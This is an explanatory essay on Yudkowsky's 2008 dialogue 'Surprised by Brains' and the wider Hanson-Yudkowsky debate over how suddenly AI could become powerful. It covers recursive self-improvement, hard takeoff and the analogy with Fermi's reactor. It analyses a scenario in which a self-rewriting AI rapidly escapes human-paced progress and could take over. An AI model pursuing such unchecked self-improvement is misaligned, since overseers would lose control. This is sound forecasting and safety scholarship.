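# "Surprised by Brains": Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue about predicting minds from the record of evolution

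## The 2008 debate and what the dialogue says

*Surprised by Brains* is a short dialogue about prediction that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 23 November 2008. Two observers who have watched evolution but have never encountered a mind argue about what early humans might do now that they have begun to talk. Yudkowsky wrote it during a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly artificial intelligence (AI) might become powerful, and the early humans stand in for the AI.

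Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked at a small research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on how to build AI with benevolent goals. The debate opened on 12 November with a puzzle from Hanson about an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so quickly that it plans to take over the world. It ran into December, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

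On 18 November, in a post reprinted as "Setting the Stage", Hanson summarised his and Yudkowsky's positions. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They differed most over the chance of a hard takeoff, or "foom" in the debate's slang, in which a single hand-coded AI goes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

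The dialogue is also largely about how differently the two men reasoned. Hanson leaned towards the outside view, which means predicting an event from how similar past events turned out, without modelling its details. Yudkowsky held that this fails when the thing in question is really new. He thought the best one can then do is reason about causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, a method he named the weak inside view. The causes he had in mind were optimization processes, his term for anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as natural selection or human thought. He measured what they achieve in bits. Blind sampling would turn up an object with forty bits of optimization about once in a trillion tries, since 2 to the power of 40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. He reckoned that an object with a thousand bits would not turn up by chance anywhere in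 the universe.

### The opening exchange and its arithmetic

Yudkowsky names his observers Believer and Skeptic. They have seen the whole history of the universe except for any intelligence, "including, somehow, themselves", so they may reason from stars and cells but not from their own minds. Yudkowsky doesn't follow this rule strictly. Skeptic later cites the economist David Ricardo, an anachronism that one reader complained about in the comments.

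Believer opens by saying that evolution has needed hundreds of thousands of years to produce each new adaptation with many working parts. Now that some brains have language, Believer expects them to build on each other's efforts and produce such things by design. Skeptic grants that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, but says they would still need another eight billion years to catch up, and the Sun will have swollen by then.

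Yudkowsky gives no working for the eight billion. A simple reconstruction yields it exactly. Suppose that evolution has a head start of about four billion years. (In a post four days earlier Yudkowsky had nine billion years pass between the Big Bang and the first replicator, which leaves between four and five billion for life.) Let evolution make one unit of progress every billion years, and let brains start from nothing and make one and a half. After *t* billion years evolution stands at 4 + *t* and brains stand at 1.5*t*. They draw level when

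1.5*t* = 4 + *t*, so *t* = 8.

In general the wait is *L* / (*r* − 1), where *L* is the head start and *r* is how many times faster brains run. Believer replies that the speed advantage is "more like three orders of magnitude". Setting *r* to 1,000 gives four billion divided by 999, or about four million years. This wait is shorter by a factor of two thousand, so it would end long before the Sun swells.

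Believer's other figure, that brains will design whole machines within centuries, is the time for one design, not the time to match everything evolution has made. It follows from the same ratio, since a thousandth of a few hundred thousand years is a few hundred years. In both the online text and the book, Believer repeats Skeptic's 50% as "Thirty percent?" The discrepancy has no consequence, since at 30% the wait would be more than thirteen billion years.

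The calculation leaves out much of what the two are arguing about, because it assumes that brains invent at a fixed speed. Believer's case rests on brains accumulating ideas, and if that accumulation speeds up later inventions, the estimate of four million years is too long.

### Skeptic's objections

Skeptic argues that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without ending life as we know it, and asks why that should change because one group of hominids can send low-bandwidth signals over their vocal cords. Believer answers that the lack of precedent is what they are discussing, and adds that there is one precedent anyway, the first molecule that copied itself. Skeptic accepts the example, but says that all our knowledge of optimization comes from replicators, and that their history shows that searching through a space of designs takes millions of years.

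Believer next makes a bad argument that brains must be more sophisticated than natural selection because evolution designed them, whereas natural selection started by accident. Believer adds that anyone can see this by looking at them. Skeptic easily rebuts this by pointing out that a hand axe is far less sophisticated than a dividing cell. Skeptic suggests that natural selection may create complex designs because its principles are simple, while the folds of a brain may be good only for chipping stone quickly. Believer can reply only that hominids have just got started.

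Skeptic then argues that even if brains are more efficient, there must be a law of diminishing returns. Believer has some evidence against this. Brains have grown steadily larger over time, which is hard to explain if returns are diminishing, and the recent hominids suggest that further growth is even more advantageous once a brain is large. Skeptic attributes the growth to sexual selection, meaning that large brains may have spread because they attracted mates, much as large tails did in peacocks. Both explanations fit what the two can observe, and neither speaker proposes a test to distinguish them.

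Skeptic then tries to reduce the idea to absurdity by asking why, if many brains can produce complex machinery in a century, a brain the size of a planet couldn't do it in a day. Believer protests that this is a straw man, but under pressure gives it a 10% probability. They then argue about units of time. Skeptic thinks of a day as one of the 365,242 in a millennium, too short for anything to happen. Believer thinks of it as 86,400 seconds, and a brain can see a fly, target it and eat it in one second. Skeptic retorts that chemical reactions in cells take nanoseconds, which is true but doesn't help estimate how long a design takes.

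Believer has the most trouble with Skeptic's objection that brains can't make things. Cells build things with ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, but brains have no ribosomes. Skeptic says that however well hominids think, they will just run around the plains in "really optimized patterns" until they fall over. Believer says that brains will find some other way of making things. Skeptic offers to start worrying in a hundred million years, when that way has evolved. Believer answers that the brains will *think* of a way, and Skeptic replies that this treats brains as magic fairy dust.

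Skeptic's reply is a fair argument, because "they'll think of a way" would answer any objection. But Skeptic had already mentioned hand axes, and neither observer noticed that these pointed to the missing answer. A creature that can shape one stone with another can use its tools to make better tools, which is roughly how people got from flint to lathes.

### Abstraction and the compressible search space

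Skeptic's last general objection is that Believer has no mechanism by which anything could go faster than evolution. To learn whether a mutation helps, evolution has to run millions of trials in the real world, and a change in the environment can undo the result. Believer answers with one word, "abstraction", and struggles to explain it, saying that a brain looks at the fitness of a few points in the search space, does some complicated processing, and leaps to a much higher point. Skeptic asks whether this works by clairvoyance or precognition. Believer then says that the fitness of one point tells you something about other points because the search space is compressible.

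The claim is sound, and an example makes it less mysterious than Believer does. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion settings. Someone who can learn only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a hundred tries are enough, because every click rules out billions of untested settings. A space is compressible when it has regularities that let a searcher skip most of it. Abstraction is the ability to find and use those regularities.

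Skeptic's flat denial that you can learn about one point from another would also rule out natural selection, which relies on the same thing. Yudkowsky had written a few days before that when replicators make errors in copying themselves, they try out designs similar to ones that already work. That would achieve nothing if good designs did not tend to have good neighbours. But evolution can take only short steps. In a post the day after the dialogue, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, he contrasted humans, who get all the cases of addition at once by grasping the concept, with imaginary creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. The creatures first become able to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on until they have covered most cases that matter to them and there is no longer any advantage in evolving addition as such.

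A commenter under the dialogue raised the harder difficulty that a self-improving AI searches the space of all possible programs, which is not compressible as a whole, though parts of it are. Another reader answered that human programmers face the same space and do well by keeping to the part that high-level programming languages reach. This is a good reply, but it makes compressibility depend on the particular problem, so the success of human brains with axes and engines does not show that the problem of designing better minds has shortcuts too.

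Believer then gets carried away, claiming that genes are on the way out, that the future belongs to ideas, and that hominids alone will carry "the burden of destiny". Skeptic replies that hominids would die within a week without plants to eat, and asks why chimpanzees, with 95% of the same genome, should not do 95% as well or at least trade with their hominid cousins. Believer suggests that returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous. When Skeptic asks why, Believer offers five guesses and says they might all be true. Skeptic finds this hard to believe. Believer sometimes does too, but expects that "in a mere ten or twenty million years" there will be no choice.

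### Both observers were too cautious

The dialogue ends there, without a narrator to say who was right, because the reader already knows. Believer's forecasts were bolder than the other speaker's and closer to the truth, but they were still far too timid.

Comparing the predictions with what happened requires a starting date, and Yudkowsky gives none. The hominids in the dialogue have hand axes and have only just begun to use language. In the same debate, Hanson dated humans to about two million years ago, farming to about ten thousand years ago, and industry to about two hundred years ago. Setting the conversation at the earliest of these dates favors Believer, since a later start would make the errors larger.

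Believer's grandest forecast comes at the end of a speech about intellectual courage, which urges people to stop worrying about how they sound in front of their friends and to imagine futures as absurd as the present would once have seemed. Believer then predicts that a billion years from now, when brains are more highly evolved, they will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as one decade. Humans managed it within two million years, about five hundred times sooner, and without waiting for better brains. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor is one possible example. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the reactor on 2 December 1942. It had fifty-seven layers of graphite and uranium and tens of thousands of blocks. Most of those blocks were alike, so a computer system is perhaps a better example.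 Douglas Engelbart published his plan for using computers to extend human thinking in 1962, and by 1968 his group could show an audience in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing.

These cases also suggest that Believer's wild guess of a thousandfold speed advantage, which so shocked Skeptic, was low by a factor of ten or more. If evolution takes 300,000 years to produce a complex adaptation (a round figure within Believer's "hundreds of thousands") and Engelbart's group took six years to build its system, the ratio is 50,000. The two products are hardly comparable, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

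Believer also thinks that "as little as a million years" might separate the invention of a way to store information with lasting digital accuracy from the building of machines as complicated as cells. Writing is about five thousand years old. It is digital in the relevant sense because a scribe can restore a smudged letter to one of a fixed set of signs, so errors need not pile up from copy to copy. Whether people have since built anything as complicated as a cell depends on the measure. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, while the genome of a common bacterium has a few million letters, but a processor cannot feed, repair or copy itself. If a processor counts, Believer allowed two hundred times too long; otherwise, the only conclusion is that less than 1% of the allotted time has passed. Less than a century has passed if the count starts with electronic storage instead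 of writing.

Believer's remaining forecast, which was supposed to be the safe one, was that doubt would be impossible after ten or twenty million years. By Hanson's dates, it took only two million years to get from the first humans to industry, so the forecast was too long by a factor of five to ten.

The comparison makes bold forecasters look better than it should, because Yudkowsky knew the outcome and set the conversation just before the interesting part. One commenter pointed out that Believer's sense that something is about to happen owes a lot to the fact that humans already exist, and that an observer at a random earlier time would have had a much harder job. A Believer who made the same speech three hundred million years earlier, based on fish and early reptiles, would have been right about what brains could eventually do but wrong about the timing by hundreds of millions of years.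 The dialogue contains no advice on how forecasters can tell which of these situations they are in.

### What Yudkowsky claimed for it

During the debate, Yudkowsky had often warned against surface analogies, which carry a pattern from one case to another without asking whether the same causes are at work. A reader asked how the dialogue was not a surface analogy. "It is," Yudkowsky answered. "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Another reader called the dialogue a brilliant parable on behalf of possibility which, "as Eli freely admits", has no bearing on probability.

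Later in the thread someone asked Yudkowsky by name whether the effect of humans on other species was a useful guide to the effect of AI on humans. The reply was guarded. AIs are not like humans, and their arrival will not be like the arrival of human intelligence. The writer of the reply had chosen the analogy with care, "using knowledge not itself contained in the analogy", and its main point was to avoid absurdity bias, which is the habit of giving a prediction too low a probability because it sounds ridiculous beside past experience. (Neither answer is among the three comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint under their own names. The attribution to Yudkowsky rests on the context: one reader credits him with the first admission, and the second answers a question put to him and speaks as the author of the analogy.)

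The dialogue serves this modest purpose well. Someone who dismissed a hard takeoff only because nothing like it had ever happened would be using Skeptic's opening argument, and would have to explain why it deserves more trust now than it did on the savannah. But Hanson based his figure of less than 1% on studies of economic growth, not on a feeling that the idea was silly. In those studies, he found a few abrupt changes of speed over the whole history of life and no sign that the next would be confined to a single machine. To change his mind, Yudkowsky needed to show that such a record is the wrong thing to extrapolate from.

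## Whether past trends can predict a new kind of process

Yudkowsky distrusts such a record because a trend depends on the causes that produce it, and a new optimization process changes those causes. He concludes that once the new process is running, the old trend no longer limits how fast change can happen.

He had explained this reasoning five days before the dialogue, in "The Weak Inside View". He used the term "strong inside view" for cases where people understand the parts of a problem so well that they can calculate a result nobody has seen before, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. The outside view works better when a problem resembles many earlier ones with the same causes and people tend to be too hopeful about it. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping, where people forecast when they will finish more accurately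 if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's trips to the shops. For something new, with different causes, he thought only the weak inside view was left, and from it he might conclude that things should speed up but not that the doubling time would halve.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended the curve past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that engineers cause the doublings, and that every data point came from engineers whose neurons ran at the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he argued, progress should speed up. He accepted extending the line from 2008 to 2015, because the engineers would be the same.

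*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds a calculation in which researchers run on the computers they are improving and need eighteen months of their own time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on. The series adds up to thirty-six months, by which time speed is infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe speed would become infinite, but he did believe that progress would accelerate.

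The direction is hard to dispute if the million-fold faster minds already exist. But a milder version of the experiment has been running for decades. Engineers need computers to design modern processors, and better computers haven't made the doublings come faster, presumably because each generation of chips is harder to design than the last. The three steps also remove only a reason for expecting the old rate to continue. A change of causes could slow growth as easily as speed it up, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that this particular change would make growth much faster.

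### The first replicator

Believer's precedent, the first molecule that copied itself, comes from "The First World Takeover", which Yudkowsky posted four days before the dialogue. He wrote that for billions of years, things were common only if they formed easily or lasted a long time. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star burn longer. The first replicator changed this by making its own pattern more common. In his example, a replicator with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident makes ten billion copies of itself, which raises the chance of encountering that pattern to 10⁻²⁰. The copying errors mattered more, because they started the search through neighbouring designs.

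Yudkowsky argued that nobody could have foreseen this by extending earlier trends. A forecaster would have had to model the causes in enough detail to picture a kind of search that had never existed. He then admitted that he probably wouldn't have managed it either, and might have expected the replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop. This is a large concession, because although the origin of life shows a trend failing, it doesn't count as a success for the weak inside view if Yudkowsky doubts that he could have used it. In "The Weak Inside View" he had also tried to think of a historical case where the two methods conflicted, to see which did better, and had not found one.

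Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in the account. His own forecast already allowed for sudden breaks, so he had no need to dispute it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Skeptic extends a single slow trend, whereas Hanson predicted another jump from a record of past jumps. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he counted perhaps four past events when growth abruptly sped up, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth was roughly steady between these events, and he called each steady period a growth mode. He gave most of the figures for these modes in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). The figure for brains comes from his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

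| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | What doubled | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million | size of the largest brains | 34 million years | 16 |
| Hunting | about 2 million | human population | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 10,000 | population and output | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 200 | world output | 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Hanson wrote that if the next jump were similar, the world economy would double every week to month. He also thought the jump might be near. If each mode of growth lasts for a similar number of doublings, industry had already passed that number. Even if industry lasted for sixteen doublings, as the growth in brain size did, the next change would be due by about 2075.

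The data only loosely support the forecast. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. "A week to a month" fits better with a doubling time of 6.3 years, which Hanson had estimated for industry once it has fully replaced the older economy. That estimate depends on the choice of model. He fitted two models to the same 54 estimates of past output. The one he preferred, which lets one growth mode blend gradually into the next, had an average error of 1.7% and put the next doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A plain sum of four growth curves had an average error of 1.8% and put it anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Because the two models fit the record almost equally well, the record can't be used to decide between such different forecasts.

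Both versions also assume that the size of each jump is a fresh draw from the same distribution, which Yudkowsky doubted. Hanson was not dogmatic about it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. That is "one or two bits of surprise", about as much as seeing one coin toss, or two in a row, come up heads.

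His record still poses a problem for Yudkowsky's three steps. Farming and industry also changed the causes of growth, yet the jumps were of roughly similar size. If a pattern can hold through the change from foraging to factories, a change of causes doesn't by itself make it useless.

Yudkowsky answered that one important cause had stayed the same throughout. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", from June 2008, he separated the thing that does the optimizing from the things it produces. Cats don't improve the evolution that built them, and people invent sciences with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. A few exceptions, such as sex, changed how natural selection itself works, and he thought these began new epochs. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be the first optimizer with no part protected from change. If the next great innovation were instead a series of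 pills, each adding five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years. A forecast that the economy would double every month after either event had to be much too fast for the pills or much too slow for the AI.

Hanson replied that his figure was an average over whatever might come next, and that he had never claimed all innovations would have the same effect. This is a fair defence of the figure, but it also means that anyone with good reason to expect a self-improving AI in particular should adjust it.

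### Tested and untested abstractions

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" Hanson denied that he was comparing surfaces while Yudkowsky looked at causes. He argued that all reasoning ignores some details, and that the right ones to ignore depend on the purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length and the mass of its head. Its colour matters only if someone wants to hang it on a wall. For the creation of machine minds, he preferred the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had tried these on many kinds of events over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his theory of optimization largely by himself.

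Yudkowsky responded in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that one must ask where such concepts come from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or from the chemistry of the poison, without ever having seen anyone drink it. Hanson had written that how burdensome a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is hard to pack. Anyone can see this by picturing the packing, so Hanson's list already relied on a causal picture. Similarly, he thought that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word, "singularity", nearly assumed the conclusion.

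The hammer example supports Yudkowsky's account of where concepts come from, but it doesn't help him much with the choice between theories. People's causal picture of packing is reliable because they have packed many bags, but nobody had watched an AI redesign itself.

Hanson had already tried to test the theory against history, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took it to predict that the greatest speedups came with new optimizers, meaning natural selection and human culture, and that smaller ones came with improvements to an optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science. The dates didn't fit well. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, he thought perhaps two were among the smaller improvements and none were new optimizers. He granted that the fossil record is poor. In the more recent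 data, which were better, the arrival of humans should have stood out, but it was a jump of about the same size as farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. He gave a less direct history in which farming led to surpluses, then to cities and specialists, and then to writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change to the optimizer to cause a speedup in the future if such changes hadn't caused the speedups of the past.

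Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in November, in "Observing Optimization". He argued that counting people, animals or goods is a poor way to measure how fast a process finds new designs. Wolves that burn 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may spread through the species while the total number of wolves falls. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which fossils and economic statistics hardly show. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that the need for data depended on how much weight he wanted to put on the concepts. He said that forecasting the next doubling time requires a close fit to data, but answering an easy question, such as whether there should be fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian period, does not.

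The point about wolves is right, but it also means that growth figures can't support the theory if they are too far removed from optimization to count against it. The rabbit question is easy because biologists had already tested the theory of evolution in thousands of other ways.

### What Skeptic should have believed

The dialogue can't settle this question, because Yudkowsky picked a case in which a surprise followed. A writer with the opposite aim could have picked the first bees to dance directions to flowers. In that version, the Believer would point out that an insect had begun to share information, and would wrongly predict that bees would build cities within a few million years.

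A rough calculation illustrates what forecast the record alone would have justified. The 600 million years since the first animal brains contain 600 periods of a million years each, and brains did not outpace evolution in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 / (*n* + 2), which here is 1/602, or about 0.17%. The chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* periods is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Believer thought that doubt could last at most twenty million years, and over that span the chance is 20/621, or about 3%.

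So Skeptic could have put the odds very low and still have reasoned well. Counting the first replicator as an earlier case doesn't change this. It shows that such great breaks can happen, but one in about 13 billion years is extremely rare, and the same rule gives only about a 0.3% chance of another in the next twenty million.

To get from 3% to even odds, Believer needed evidence about thirty times more likely to appear if a break was coming than if it wasn't. The growth of brains was weaker evidence than that, since sexual selection could explain it. The speed at which a brain catches a fly was no help, because brains had been fast through all the uneventful periods. Language was much better evidence. Yudkowsky had noted in June that what a cat learns in its life dies with it, but hominids who talk can pass on what they learn. If no earlier brain could do this to any great extent, 600 million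 uneventful years are weak evidence about what happens when one can. Believer mentions that hominids have just started to accumulate ideas, but doesn't use this when Skeptic brings up the long history of animal brains.

The observers could have checked by watching whether each generation made better tools than the one before. For a long time the result would have favoured Skeptic, since real hand axes changed very little over more than a million years.

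### Choosing the reference class

Near the end of the debate, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson complained that he still hadn't heard a good reason to expect a hard takeoff. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting that one AI would grow in ability by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Hanson said historical trends didn't suggest such growth, and he asked why anyone should accept Yudkowsky's preferred reference class, which had only two members, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. In the comments Yudkowsky corrected the figures but did not defend the reference class. He expected some years of work before the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that.

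Yudkowsky had given part of an answer earlier, when he said that he would compare self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, and only to indicate how large an event it would be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds that a graph of how much complex order appeared on Earth per unit of time would have two great breaks, one when natural selection began and one when human engineering did. These are the right cases if the arrival of a new optimizer is what matters. But that is the theory in dispute, so the two cases illustrate it but aren't independent evidence for it. Hanson's cases have a similar weakness. He chose them because growth sped up at them, so they can't be used to estimate how often a promising innovation fails to speed up growth.

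Yudkowsky recalls an online critic who put the whole subject in a different class, "beliefs in coming of a new world", and gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%. That rate depends on how the class is described, since a class of beliefs that machines would transform society would include some correct predictions about the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He thought the outside view got its good reputation from cases like Christmas shopping, where the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. When everyone finds a different class obvious, forecasters are probably applying the outside view to a case too unlike past ones. He admitted that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, but said he at least knew how to examine a model's parts and compare them with evidence.

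He found better support for his first step in economics. For years, high inflation had gone with low unemployment, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. When the US central bank accepted more inflation in the hope of creating more jobs, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists must model the behaviour that produces such patterns. In this case a trend failed because its causes changed, and economists could explain the failure by those causes, but that doesn't show that a model of the causes will forecast well. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that much can go wrong with curves nobody can observe directly.

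### The record of AI forecasts

Since the 2008 dialogue, AI forecasters could start from how slowly most technologies develop and spread, or they could extend the trends in AI itself. The second method has done well. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years and had reached roughly an hour. Three more doublings would make it eight hours by December 2026. By then the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the extrapolation was about right or somewhat too low.

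More cautious forecasters have generally done worse. Those who started from base rates tended to expect too little of AI, even when they had a good record on other subjects. Their errors are some evidence against applying the usual base rates to AI. The evidence is limited because it covers only a few years and one technology, and because a forecaster who underestimates AI on one question is likely to do so on the next.

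These results count against Skeptic's habit of assuming that little will change, but they don't decide between Hanson and Yudkowsky. METR's curve held while human researchers, with more chips and money each year, were still doing most of the work, and Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't bet against a trend under such conditions. He predicted that the curves would bend sharply upwards once AI did the research. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so his prediction is now being tested. Progress slightly ahead of an old curve is weak evidence for him, since extra spending could also produce it.

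## Whether a small change in a brain can bring a large jump in ability

Yudkowsky's prediction also requires that a small improvement in a mind can sometimes make it much more capable. His main evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Surprised by Brains*, Skeptic doubts that the gap could be large. Skeptic argues that the two lineages split only a few million years ago, so most of the optimization that produced hominid brains also produced chimpanzee brains, and that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans because they share 95% of the genome.

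The genome figure doesn't support this. Five per cent of a genome is still about 150 million letters of DNA, and a few of those may matter far more than the rest. Similarly, a ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit is 90% correct but won't reach the right person. Skeptic's point about time is harder to answer. If animal brains are 600 million years old and the lineages split about six million years ago, humans and chimpanzees share 99% of the history of brains. Anyone who thought that brains improve at a steady rate should have expected hominids to be only slightly ahead.

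### Five sources of discontinuity

Believer answers with several guesses. Over the next two days, Yudkowsky's posts *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and *Recursion, Magic* listed five ways for ability to jump. He didn't match Believer's guesses to this list, but most of them fit it.

| Source | How ability could jump | Believer's nearest guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cascades | One improvement opens the way to the next | Hominids began a run of genetic changes that chimpanzees never started |
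| Cycles | A process feeds its output back into itself | Learning earns compound interest while the young grow up |
| Insight | One abstract idea makes many problems cheaper to solve | Slightly better abstraction lets a mind search much faster |
| Recursion | A mind improves the machinery that does the improving | A brain becomes powerful enough to control itself |
| Magic | A smarter mind finds methods that lesser minds can't imagine | None |

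Believer's remaining guess is that thinking has a critical threshold, so that adding one missing part produces a large jump in ability. Yudkowsky returned to this idea in *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December 2008, and objected that evolution can't add the last part to a brain that doesn't work without it, because every earlier stage had to be useful too. Geneticists once had a candidate for such a part in FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech and which seemed to have evolved unusually fast in humans. According to *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), the fast evolution was an artifact, and the gene has many other functions.

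A cascade avoids this problem. Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other apes helped hominids to model themselves, which led to language, then politics, and then selection for outwitting rivals. No single step had to be large, and natural selection didn't have to speed up. He admitted that fossils don't reveal the order of events, and that it seems very hard to predict which changes will set off a cascade. The idea can therefore explain the gap after the fact, but it doesn't help judge whether a particular AI is about to start a cascade.

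Yudkowsky's example of insight was Newton's calculus, which made a huge set of problems easier at once. Hanson replied in the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that insights vary enormously in scope, with probably many small ones and only a few large ones. If he is right, a project that improves through thousands of small insights will usually improve smoothly, though it may still find a large one.

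Magic is an argument for expecting surprises rather than a mechanism. Yudkowsky argued that a smarter mind should be expected to surprise people, just as nanotechnology would have surprised Victorians, who would have predicted flying machines instead. That is a good reason to be less certain about what a smarter mind could do, but not a reason to expect a jump, because there may also be obstacles that nobody has imagined.

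### The compiler and the uranium pile

A compiler translates programs into machine code, and an optimizing compiler also makes them run faster. Running an optimizing compiler on itself normally helps only once, because the faster version still produces the same machine code. Yudkowsky imagined one that stops looking for speedups when its time runs out, so a faster version finds more of them. The first run makes it 20% faster. The faster compiler then gets 20% more done, which raises the total gain to 24%, and the next run raises it to 24.8%. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so the total gain never passes 25%.

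If *k* is the size of each addition relative to the last, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*),

which is 1.25 when *k* is 0.2. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

The same formula applies to the reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Here *k* is the average number of new fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. When *k* is 0.9994, a burst of neutrons dies out, with a quarter of one per cent of it left after ten thousand generations, and a steady trickle of stray neutrons builds up to about 1,700 times its original level and then stops growing. When *k* is 1.0006, both keep growing, and the burst is four hundred times its original size after ten thousand generations. Fermi pulled out a control rod in stages. The trace on the recorder climbed and levelled off after every stage except the last, when it kept climbing.

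So a tiny change in one number can make an enormous difference, but the example also shows that crossing the threshold needn't be dangerous. The reaction doubled only every two minutes, because some neutrons emerge after a delay, and Fermi let it run for twenty-eight minutes before he shut it down. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* accordingly says that a hard takeoff needs a *k* far above 1 and very little time between one improvement and the next. A reader pointed out that Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of uranium would take the pile past the threshold. Yudkowsky had no such calculation for AI, and he granted that an AI wouldn't behave as regularly as uranium, since it has to invent a new improvement each time.

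The nearest thing to an experiment was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb and could change any of them, including the rules for changing rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to further improvements, even though Lenat was helping it weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight. One reader complained that he had ignored Lenat's own explanation, that EURISKO knew too little to rewrite itself well. That was why Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of everyday knowledge.

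### Returns up to the human level

None of this shows whether *k* would be above 1 for an AI of roughly human ability. Yudkowsky tried to answer that question from the evolution of the hominids. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout their history, so if better brains had become steadily harder to find, each improvement should have taken longer than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Yudkowsky conceded that three names in the fossil record don't measure improvement, but he thought throats, tools and campfires gave the same impression of steady or slightly accelerating progress.

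He had a better argument, based on brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favor the energy saving and brains would shrink. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, or three times the size expected for a primate of our build. Better brain design seems to have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

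Population genetics supports him up to a point. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals and, if it does spread, takes about 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations. Among 10,000 individuals, a mutation worth 1% has a 2% chance and takes about 1,800 generations. One worth 0.1% has a tenth the chance and takes ten times as long. If each improvement had brought a smaller advantage than the last, the evolution of brains would nearly have stopped.

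This shows that cleverer hominids kept having more children, but not that they kept becoming cleverer at the same rate. Yudkowsky accepted that the first could be true without the second. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems smartest, as Skeptic's theory of sexual selection implies, a tiny advantage in wit brings a large reproductive advantage. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and that the returns to further brain growth may have levelled off recently. Difficult births could explain the levelling off, but it still leaves the evidence weakest at the human level, where his argument most depends on it.

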